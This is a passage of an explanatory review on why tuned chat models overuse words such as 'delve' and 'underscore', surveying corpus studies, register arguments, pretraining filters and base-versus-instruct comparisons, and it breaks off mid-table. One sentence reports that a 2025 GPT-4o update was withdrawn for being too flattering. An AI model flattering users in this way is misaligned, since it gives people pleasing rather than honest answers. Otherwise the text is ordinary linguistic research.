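# Why Aligned Language Models Overuse Certain Words: The Competing Explanations

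## What are signature words, and what needs explaining?

Chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use some words far more often than people do. This overuse first drew wide attention in scientific writing, because many researchers now draft or polish their papers with these models. In abstracts on PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and "underscores" rose from 4.50 to 45.19. No medical discovery or world event accounts for either rise.

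A signature word is a word or name that a model uses much more often than people do in the same kind of text. The usual measure is occurrences per million (opm), the number of times a word appears per million words of text. Examples include "delve" and "intricate" in abstracts, and the character name Elias, which recurs in short stories from several companies' models. The term excludes longer habits such as stock openings and routine praise, which *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups with favourite words as "verbal tics".

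### The 21 focal words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, calculated the PubMed rates from 26.7 million abstracts containing more than 5.2 billion words. They used three steps to build a list of words whose increased use could plausibly be attributed to chat models.

The two researchers first compared each word's rate in 2020, before chat models were in wide use, with its rate in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had risen by a statistically significant amount, many of them for obvious reasons, such as "omicron" and "metaverse". The researchers then independently went through the words with the largest percentage increases and removed any whose rise could be explained by scientific advances or world events. They kept a word if they disagreed about it, and stopped when they had 50 words whose rise was unexplained.

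An unexplained rise need not come from a chat model. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. So in the second step, Juzek and Ward measured the model's word use directly. They drew 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each in a couple of sentences, and then asked it to write an abstract of about 200 words from each summary. It declined a few, leaving 9,953 generated abstracts to compare with the human originals. The third step identified the focal words, which are the 21 of the 50 words with unexplained rises that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than the human authors had.

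The table gives their rates in PubMed and in the generated abstracts. The last column comes from repeating the second step with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, using the same summaries.

| Focal word | PubMed 2020 (opm) | PubMed 2024 (opm) | ChatGPT-3.5 (opm) | GPT-4o-mini (opm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| delved | 0.12 | 2.90 | 6.71 | 0.61 |
| delving | 0.12 | 2.38 | 8.72 | 0.61 |
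| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 30.19 | 58.14 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19.46 | 18.17 |
| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.37 | 0.61 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
| comprehending | 0.56 | 5.58 | 6.71 | 7.27 |
| intricacies | 0.60 | 5.22 | 15.43 | 27.25 |
| surpassing | 1.37 | 10.50 | 5.37 | 17.56 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscoring | 2.70 | 17.17 | 10.06 | 313.71 |
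| garnered | 2.44 | 13.13 | 20.80 | 173.21 |
| showcases | 0.82 | 4.31 | 28.85 | 4.24 |
| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | 138.21 | 367.61 |
| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 18.12 | 1,365.08 |
| realm | 2.25 | 10.85 | 10.74 | 54.51 |
| surpasses | 0.85 | 3.96 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| groundbreaking | 0.87 | 3.75 | 38.92 | 17.56 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319.37 | 407.59 |
| aligns | 1.55 | 5.68 | 6.71 | 19.99 |

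The entries are inflected forms of only 14 dictionary words, with four entries for "delve" alone. The list is also a narrow sample of what models overuse, because it includes a word only if the model favours it and scientists left it in biomedical papers published by early 2024. This rules out "Elias", for example. The focal words are therefore a well-documented subset of signature words, and most research on causes has used them or similar lists.

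### Why the human baseline has to match

Whether a word counts as overused depends on the human text it is compared with. In Juzek and Ward's figures, ChatGPT-3.5 used "patients" 4,417 times per million words in its abstracts. That is far above the rate of 131 in a collection made up mostly of news, but slightly below the PubMed rate of 4,776. The model used "boasts" 5.37 times per million words, which is well below the news collection's 14.11 but about 34 times the PubMed rate of 0.16. Only the comparison with PubMed separates the model's habits from the subject matter and register of medical abstracts.

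*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) matches human and model text more closely. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut each one near the middle, and had GPT-4.1-mini write an ending from the first half, so every model ending has a human counterpart with the same beginning. Within a window of twelve words, the English verb "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human endings and 5,180 of the model's, and "additionally" appeared in none of the human endings and 421 of the model's. The design may enlarge these gaps because the model always gave its single most likely continuation, whereas chat services normally add some randomness. When Juzek added randomness, the ranking of overused words barely changed, but a stable ranking does not settle how large the gaps would be in everyday use. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*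 (2025) summarises an experiment with longer passages, in which models continued 500-word human texts and GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

The baseline for names is looser. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as bare as "Write a story," and compared them with 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times in the novels. At least one of just 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appears in 88.3% of the models' stories. Novels differ from a few hundred words written on request, so short stories by people given the same prompt would be a better comparison. It is hard to imagine that this would close a 900-fold gap. Hamilton and Mimno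 also checked amateur stories written for a Reddit forum of writing prompts and found rates close to those in the novels.

### How developers train a chat model

The explanations differ mainly over where in training a word picks up its excess, so they are hard to follow without the stages.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network processes an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may well produce more quiz questions, because that is what tends to follow one in the training text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the process for a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public.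 They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled web text and academic PDFs, then added 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate good answers to example requests. The answers can come from hired writers or from other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as "written by humans or existing models" but doesn't give the proportions.

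The next stage, preference tuning, uses judgements about which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of two common methods, human raters compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also describes the KL penalty, which discourages the chat model from drifting away from its state before this stage. The symbol β represents the penalty's strength, and a smaller β allows larger changes. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview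 for engineers, the model writes no new answers during DPO, so it can learn only from the wording in the collected pairs.

Technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South, as Juzek and Ward (2025) point out in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, but developers publish little about who these people are or what instructions they follow. Sometimes preference tuning relies on a model's judgments instead of a person's. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two parts of the DPO data for Olmo 3, and no human rater compares the answers in either. One part consists of 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, on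 the assumption that the larger model writes better. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the answers of 23 open models.

Many recent models then go through more reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. This kind of checker gives a correct answer the same reward whatever words surround it. Other reward signals respond to wording and tone. OpenAI uses a mixture of signals. In April 2025, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in an update to GPT-4o. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too flattering.

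### The puzzle, in four questions

Juzek and Ward call the question of why models use certain words so often "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation." The puzzle includes at least four smaller questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

A theory of signature words needs to explain why language models favour certain words when others would also work. For example, in one pair of abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for Juzek and Ward, a study "delves into" the effects of blood pressure in the first version and "explores" them in the second. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million full papers and found that 796 surged after 2022. Those words are typically formal and analytical, such as "establish" and "underscore", while the 199 that declined include plain ones such as "good"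 and "happen". The pattern extends beyond English. Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" among the most overused words in 24 of 34 languages, so the history of one English word can explain only part of the pattern.

An explanation has to account for the size of the overuse. A mild preference for "underscore" might double its frequency, but GPT-4o-mini used it about 170 times as often as PubMed authors do. Almost all the focal words were already slowly becoming more common in abstracts before ChatGPT appeared. Something in training has to turn a modest tendency, wherever it came from, into a very large one.

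Models also differ in which words they overuse, even within one company. Between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 opm, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Juzek ranked English words by how much each model overuses them and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning an identical order. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.85 against Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 against Google's Gemini. Chance does not explain the difference, since reruns of GPT-4.1-mini on different samples of sentences scored about 0.96 against each other. The contrast is easier to see in names. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) collects reports of Claude naming invented software developers Marcus Chen and of GPT models repeatedly naming a heroine Elara Voss. In poetry, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) identifies words that occur only in the output of a single model or model family. Overuse of a word can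 also start suddenly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

We also need to explain why signature words last. By the spring of 2024 people were mocking "delve" on social media, and developers had good reason to get rid of it. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, followed 80 suspect terms through 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The share of articles containing "delves" peaked at 3.4% in 2024 and dropped to 1.4% in 2025, while "underscores" kept climbing, from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in the final year, and most of the others continued to rise. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what models write, since an author who knows that "delves" looks machine-written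 can delete it. Direct measurements would be better, but Wu and colleagues found few for the newest models. They note that OpenAI was still addressing stock terminology in its guidance on new models in September 2026.

### The competing explanations

Six explanations account for most of the debate:

- The words are common in the human text that models read in pretraining, or in some register of it, and the models reproduce what they read.
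- Human raters slightly prefer answers that contain these words, and preference tuning passes their taste on to the model.
- The words belong to the everyday English of the countries where developers hire raters, with Nigeria the usual example.
- Reward models give certain words more credit than the raters' judgements justify, and training steers the chat model towards them.
- Preference tuning sharpens the model's output, so that a word with a small lead over its synonyms ends up crowding them out.
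- Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, and the older models' favourite words come with it.

Juzek and Ward's own list of candidates is somewhat different. It includes the design of the network, the algorithm that cuts text into tokens, and the possibility that a request for scientific prose is enough to produce words like "intricate". Training on machine-written text was also an early candidate. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) reports that three models produced the same odd phrases in fiction, such as "hung in the air", and suggests that their tuning data overlapped or that one was trained on another's output.

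All six explanations can be true at once, and Juzek and Ward think it likely that several factors contribute. Raters might give "underscore" a small advantage, sharpening might multiply it, and the next model might learn the result from the last one's answers. This overlap makes the evidence hard to interpret. For instance, comparisons of models before and after tuning suggest that preference tuning plays a part, but a word could become more common at that stage because of the raters' taste, their regional English, a quirk of the reward model, or sharpening alone.

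## Did the models learn these words from ordinary human text?

Pretraining is the first explanation to check, because a base model learns its vocabulary from mostly human text. This explanation has two versions. On the frequency account, signature words are common in pretraining text as a whole, and chat models use them about as often as they appear there. On the register account, the words are common only in some registers, especially academic and corporate prose, and developers have steered their assistants toward those registers. The two accounts need separate tests because a word can be rare in human writing overall but common in grant applications.

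### The frequency account

The frequency account relies on a sound mechanism. A base model gives each possible next word a probability, and it predicts best when those probabilities match how often people use each word in that context. If it draws words in proportion to these probabilities, its output should contain each word about as often as its training text does.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that word frequencies in the training text, or something correlated with them, affect a base model. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on four web collections, and compared the word frequencies of each collection with those of ten standard tests. Their measure is −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the training text. The value is low when the test's words are common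 in the training text. On every test, collections with lower values produced more accurate models. The researchers also filtered one collection to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven target tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which the measure fell, while four other tests showed no such trend. The experiment measured test scores, not which words the models write.

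Ordinary human text can explain the signature words only if it contains enough of them. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward looked for the focal words in four collections that may resemble parts of it: PubMed abstracts, abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the Leipzig collection (mostly news), and Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages. The table compares the frequencies of 12 of the 21 words, in occurrences per million.

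| Focal word | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | PubMed | arXiv | Leipzig | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| advancements | 319.37 | 15.53 | 22.54 | 2.56 | 1.11 |
| delves | 183.17 | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 6.22 | 17.87 | 4.79 | 2.13 |
| emphasizing | 138.21 | 9.92 | 10.21 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| underscores | 60.39 | 4.91 | 4.95 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| groundbreaking | 38.92 | 1.02 | 2.47 | 5.91 | 2.26 |
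| garnered | 20.80 | 2.74 | 4.09 | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| aligns | 6.71 | 1.89 | 6.68 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| realm | 10.74 | 2.27 | 11.53 | 9.22 | 8.46 |
| surpassing | 5.37 | 1.51 | 7.61 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| boasts | 5.37 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 14.11 | 1.48 |
| surpasses | 4.03 | 1.04 | 11.16 | 1.14 | 0.40 |

Seventeen of the 21 focal words are more common in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts than in any of the four collections, although the difference for "aligns" is small. Of the four exceptions, in the last four rows, "boasts" is more common in news and the other three are more common on arXiv, presumably because so many papers there report that one method surpasses another. The frequency account could be right for these four words. It is far off for "delves", which is 57 times as common in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts as in the collection where it appears most often.

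The human figures are averages over all the years in each collection. Decades in which the words were rarer pull the averages down, while 2023 and 2024, when many authors were already using ChatGPT, push them up. Neither effect could explain the gap between human and model use of "delves", because the word's PubMed rate was still far below the model's in early 2024, after ChatGPT had raised it.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the training data is secret. The words might be common in books, marketing copy, company reports or student essays, none of which are in the four collections. But if half of ChatGPT's training text used "delves" as often as arXiv abstracts do, the other half would have to average about 363 uses per million words for the overall rate to reach 183. That is 29 uses in every 80,000-word book, which readers would have noticed. A modest amount of unseen text could easily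 account for the rate of a word like "aligns". The name "Elias" is as hard to explain this way as "delves", since it is rare in novels by people.

Juzek and Ward also compared several national varieties of English and found none in which the focal words were especially common. They concluded that the training data was probably not the source of the overuse, but they still suspect it influences models' word choice somewhat.

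### How far a change of register can go

Word rates averaged over a whole collection can hide large differences between registers. Juzek and Ward point out that if asking for scientific prose is enough to produce words like "intricate", something must still explain why the model connects those words with science. According to the register account, it does so because human writers use them in scientific prose.

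A word's overall rate is a weighted average. It is the sum, over all registers, of each register's share of the text multiplied by the word's rate within that register:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose a word appears 101 times per million words in people's formal prose and once per million in everything else they write. If formal prose makes up 4% of what people write, the overall rate is (0.04 × 101) + (0.96 × 1) = 5 per million. If an assistant uses the word at the same rates but formal prose makes up 49% of its output, its overall rate is (0.49 × 101) + (0.51 × 1) = 50 per million. The word is ten times as common only because the assistant writes a larger share of formal prose.

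This could explain much of what people notice in everyday use. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a text message and it replies in the style of an annual report, many words will seem out of place even though they appear at rates that are normal for annual reports.

But an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it. In the example, even if the assistant wrote only formal prose, the word would not exceed 101 opm. This makes scientific abstracts a useful test. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote only abstracts for Juzek and Ward, so that register already made up 100% of its output. The model still used "delves" about 870 times as often as PubMed authors did in 2020, and "intricate" 26 times as often. A change in the mix of registers cannot produce either figure, so the rate within the register must have risen.

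The model's abstracts might still contain more sentences where "delves" fits, such as openings about what a study does. In their later study, Juzek and Ward largely removed this difference by fixing the beginning of each text. They gave the first half of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to a small Llama base model and to its instruction-tuned version, which has gone through SFT and preference tuning. They compared the continuations with the real second halves. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors.

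The register account could still be right if the models import words into their abstracts from another register, such as course descriptions or book blurbs, where "delves" might be common. But at least one human register would have to use "delves" 183 times per million words, and nobody has identified one. The narrower the proposed register, the less it explains, because we would then also have to explain why a model would write medical abstracts in the style of a blurb.

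### Do tuned models drift into formal prose?

If developers have steered assistants towards academic and corporate prose, as the register account holds, tuned models should also drift towards the overall style of that prose, even when the task calls for something else, and base models should drift less.

Linguists can measure this with a method that Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts 67 features of a text, such as pronouns, past-tense verbs and passives, and combines those that tend to occur together into six scales. One scale runs from "involved" writing, which is personal and interactive, to "informational" writing, which is dense with facts. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied this method to 16 models in English and used a similar method with eight scales in Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words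 of a human text, had it continue in the same style, and compared the result with the original continuation.

In English, most models drifted towards informational writing and explicit reference, which means spelling out what a text refers to where people would rely on the situation. The largest Llama 3.1 base model matched human style most closely. Its average drift was about as large as the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well on explicit reference, where most of the others failed. The Czech results can't confirm that base models match human style better, because most of these models could not produce usable Czech. The models that could write it drifted much further from human style than they did in English.

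Two of the English results fit the register account particularly well. The first compares GPT-3.5's chat model with a mode that simply continues text. The two differed mainly in fiction, while their news and academic texts were similar, as one would expect if chat training moves all writing towards an informational style. (The continuation mode is not a true base model, since it had also gone through RLHF.) In the second, Milička and colleagues replaced their short instruction with the long one that ChatGPT used in November 2023, which had leaked. With the long instruction, GPT-3.5's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. Telling a model that it is ChatGPT can apparently shift its register without further training. However, the long instruction also required an extra request after each text, so the persona was not the only difference between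 the two set-ups.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that continuing a text is an odd test of register, because the model only has to keep up the style of the first half. They instead described the situation, such as a forum where users write stories from each other's prompts, and left the model to work out the appropriate style. They tested seven tuned open models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, amateur stories and BBC news. All seven differed from human writers in every register, and the larger models were not consistently closer to them. The continuation design therefore doesn't cause the drift. The experiment can't show whether tuning does, because it included no base models.

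*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found the same shift in essays that people wrote with chat models. These essays contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for only minimal edits to an essay, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. Human revisers typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

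So tuned models do drift towards impersonal, informational prose, but this may not explain their favourite words. The best evidence comes from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, who measured grammar and vocabulary in the same texts. They started from 12,000 human texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. Six models received about 500 words of each text and had to write 500 more in the same style. The models were two versions of GPT-4o, two base Llama 3 models, and the tuned versions of those Llama models.

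The base models stayed close to human rates for most grammatical features and most words, and the words they did overuse look accidental. The larger one overused "bananas" and "paperback", and the smaller one's top word was "Deborah", mainly because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text. The tuned models' overused vocabulary looks like a style. Llama overused "palpable", "unease" and "camaraderie", and GPT-4o overused "camaraderie", "intricate" and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 share their pretraining, so the pretraining text alone cannot explain the difference between them.

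The tuned style is only partly academic, although Reinhart calls it "more academic" in the notes *llm style*. GPT-4o used about twice as many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as people do, which fits that description. But it used the agentless passive ("the samples were heated"), which is common in scientific papers, only about half as often as people do. Similarly, Milička and colleagues found that most of their models moved away from the "abstract" end of a scale that Biber built largely on passives. The models seem to have picked up some habits of formal prose but not others, in a combination that matches no obvious human register.

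Reinhart and colleagues observe that words like "palpable" are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a news report. That suggests a version of the register account in which models use the language of novels in other kinds of writing. If fiction makes up a tenth of a collection, then writing everything as fiction can make a word at most ten times as common. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did. For this account to explain that, fiction would have to be less than 1% of the human text, but it was one of only six categories. The account may explain why the models' words sound literary, but it can't explain how often they appear.

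### What quality filters do to the mix

Developers filter web text for quality before pretraining on it. This might raise the share of formal prose in the training data, even before the model is trained as an assistant.

Unfiltered web text has plenty of corporate writing. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large English crawl by register. They counted about 421 billion tokens from advertisements and commercial sites, compared with 314 billion from discussion forums and 695 billion from wikis and other information sites.

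A common filter goes by the name of FineWeb-Edu. As *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains, its developers had a chat model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and then trained a small classifier to apply the same standard to 15 trillion tokens. Another widely used filter, DCLM, looks for pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured what each filter does to the mix of formats in a web collection:

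| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

This evidence gives some support to the academic half of the register account, but not to the corporate half, since both filters remove most product pages. *AboutMe* (2024) found a similar pattern in a range of earlier filters, which kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) recreated the filter behind GPT-3 and found that it gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more urban and better-educated parts of the United States.

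The tilt toward academic writing looks too small to explain the overuse. FineWeb-Edu multiplies the share of academic writing by 3.6, so a word that occurs only in academic writing becomes at most 3.6 times as common from that change alone. The extra academic text also may not contain the overused words. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu boosts ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, the home of PubMed. PubMed authors hardly ever wrote "delves" before 2023.

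A filter can also select within a format, for example by keeping the academic pages that use certain words. DCLM may do this, because a human-written page that resembles GPT-4's answers may well share some of their vocabulary. Wettig and colleagues found that changes in topic and format accounted for only 35% of DCLM's benefit on test scores, compared with 84% for FineWeb-Edu, so DCLM must also be selecting for something else. They did not count individual words. A direct test would compare the rate of "underscore" before and after filtering.

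Llama 3 offers a rough check. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that Llama 3's developers used an educational classifier to filter its pretraining data, yet the base versions used most words at close to human rates in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment. The filter did not make the base models overuse "tapestry".

### The words were already rising

Almost all the focal words were slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, so scientists were already moving towards this vocabulary without any help. This is probably the best argument that the models learned the words partly from human text. Wu and colleagues report a related trend on arXiv, where differences in complexity between texts began to shrink before November 2022.

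Like the mix of registers, the trend can explain the models' rates only up to a limit. A model that learns from text up to 2021 learns an average over those years, and that average cannot exceed the rate in the highest year. Giving more weight to recent text does not raise the average much, because "delves" was still very rare in 2020. To exceed the highest year's rate, the model would have to continue the trend past 2021, which next-word prediction does not train it to do.

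The way Juzek and Ward chose the words also makes an earlier rise less surprising. They looked for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024, which favored words that were already becoming more common. Their list would therefore include many such words even if the models' preferences had nothing to do with the trend. A fair test would check whether the focal words were rising faster before 2022 than similar formal words that the models do not overuse.

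If the focal words were rising unusually fast, that would suggest that people had begun to find them attractive. The raters who compare a model's answers could find them attractive too. Such a trend would therefore fit an explanation based on human preferences at least as well as one based on pretraining text.

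## At which stage of training do the words appear?

Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned Llama 3 models suggests that much of the overuse arises after pretraining. Some developers publish checkpoints, saved copies of a model from successive stages of training, which researchers can compare to find out when a word becomes common.

### What a comparison of checkpoints can establish

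Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. If a base model uses "underscore" about as often as people do, and the assistant made from it uses the word ten times as often in the same task, some step between the two raised the rate.

Comparing checkpoints shows only that a change happened somewhere between them. Many developers release just two versions, the base model and the finished assistant, which usually has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. Between them come SFT, preference tuning and often more reinforcement learning. If a word goes from 2 opm in the base model to 60 in the assistant, SFT might have caused the whole rise, preference tuning might have caused it, or SFT might have raised the word to 100 and preference tuning lowered it to 60. A base-to-instruct comparison can't distinguish these cases, even though the first points to the example answers as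 the source and the second to the judgements of raters or reward models.

A base model's style can also differ from human writing before any later training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 13 models with human text on 24 features of style. The base version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, differed from human text on 18 of them, and its instruct version on 22. Later training can also remove habits. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned version used none, while GPT-4.1 used 10.62.

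### The entropy test on Llama 2

In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of a model without counting words at all. They could not run this kind of test on ChatGPT, so they used Llama 2, which Meta had released in a base and a chat version. They gave both versions their 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's counterparts, and calculated the per-word entropy:

H = −(1/L) Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

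Here p(xᵢ) is a probability the model assigns, and L is the length of the text. Juzek and Ward treat the result as a measure of how "surprised" the model is. Strictly, entropy measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next, so a low value means the model is confident. Juzek and Ward later repeated the test on Llama 3 and 3.1.

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | Difference |
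|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Base | 1.616 | 1.633 | +0.017 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.051 | 0.886 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3 Base | 1.862 | 1.928 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3 Chat | 1.174 | 1.165 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 Base | 1.854 | 1.838 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 Chat | 1.731 | 1.653 | −0.078 |

In all three generations, the chat version had lower entropy than the base version on both kinds of text, and the drop was larger on ChatGPT's abstracts. Juzek and Ward concluded that SFT and RLHF might be important contributors to the overuse of the focal words. They thought the network's design was probably not a main cause, because it is the same in both versions of Llama 2.

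They also acknowledged that some other feature of ChatGPT's writing might have produced the result, and the rarity of the focal words suggests that it must have. Together, the 21 words make up about one in every 900 words of ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts. To create a gap of 0.165 in an average over all words by themselves, they would have to contribute about 150 per occurrence, whereas the average word contributes between one and two. Most of the gap must come from the rest of the text, such as its sentence patterns, its connecting phrases or the predictable order of its points. Llama's tuning data might also have included answers by models like ChatGPT, which would make such prose familiar to the chat version regardless of what raters preferred. The test is decent evidence that tuning moved Llama towards chat-model prose in general, but it provides very little evidence about "delve" in particular.

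### Which words rise between the two versions of Llama

A year later, Juzek and Ward counted words directly, in the experiment where two versions of Llama 3.2-3B completed 9,853 half-abstracts. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the other version did, and the table shows some of those with the largest percentage increases.

| Word | Base (opm) | Instruct (opm) |
|---|---|---|
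| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| staffing | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |

Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier research had said language models overuse, and 28 of them rose. Most of the 32 were their own focal words, so Meta's tuning raised many of the same words that OpenAI's model overuses.

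"Radar" and "theanine" (a compound found in tea) are not part of any chat-model style. Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts in the sample were about radar, and that the instruct version kept to the subject while the base version didn't. Each version wrote about two million words, so 0.6 opm is a single occurrence and 16.4 opm is about thirty, and those thirty could all come from a handful of texts. The chi-square test that Juzek and Ward used treats every occurrence as separate evidence, so a topic word that one text repeats many times can easily pass it.

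The size of an increase can also exaggerate the overuse. "Underscore" became 29 times as common between the base and instruct versions, but part of that rise only made up for the base version using the word less than people do. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together appeared at 14.6 opm. The instruct version's rate was 124.9 opm, less than nine times the human rate. This comparison is rough because the models wrote only second halves, where authors tend to use the word more.

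Juzek and Ward considered preference tuning the most plausible cause of the shift. They argued that the other differences between the two versions, including SFT, are not known to make models overuse words. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, because hardly anyone had tested it separately. They then looked for more direct support for the link to preference tuning by testing whether human raters prefer texts with these words.

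### Two measures for six model families

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extended the comparison to six model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. They split 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 at a sentence break near the middle and had the base and instruct versions of each model write the second half. They then removed chatty remarks and repeated passages from the output, and cleaned the human text the same way.

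Their method guards against the "radar" problem by counting whether a word is present instead of how often it occurs. From each second half, they took a stretch of 50 words at the same relative position in the human, base and instruct texts. They grouped inflected forms, so that "delves" counts as "delve". If a word appears in c of R stretches, its prevalence is

prevalence = (c + ½) / (R + 1)

The added half stops a word that never appears from having a prevalence of zero. Thirty mentions of "radar" in three abstracts now count as three at most.

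The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a word is the difference between its prevalence in the model's text and in the human text:

LAS = model − human

A word that appears in 18% of the model's stretches and 10% of the human ones has a LAS of 0.08. A negative score means that the model underuses the word.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) brings in the base model. It estimates how much of a word's overuse is new in the instruct version:

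TPS = min(instruct − human, instruct − base) − max(0, base − human)

Suppose a word appears in 10% of the stretches of human text, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's rate is 0.10 higher than the human rate and 0.08 higher than the base model's. The formula takes the smaller difference, 0.08, and subtracts the 0.02 by which the base model's rate exceeds the human rate, which leaves 0.06.

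The next table gives both scores for seven words, averaged over the six families.

| Word | LAS of instruct models | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| suggest | 0.093 | below 0.052 |
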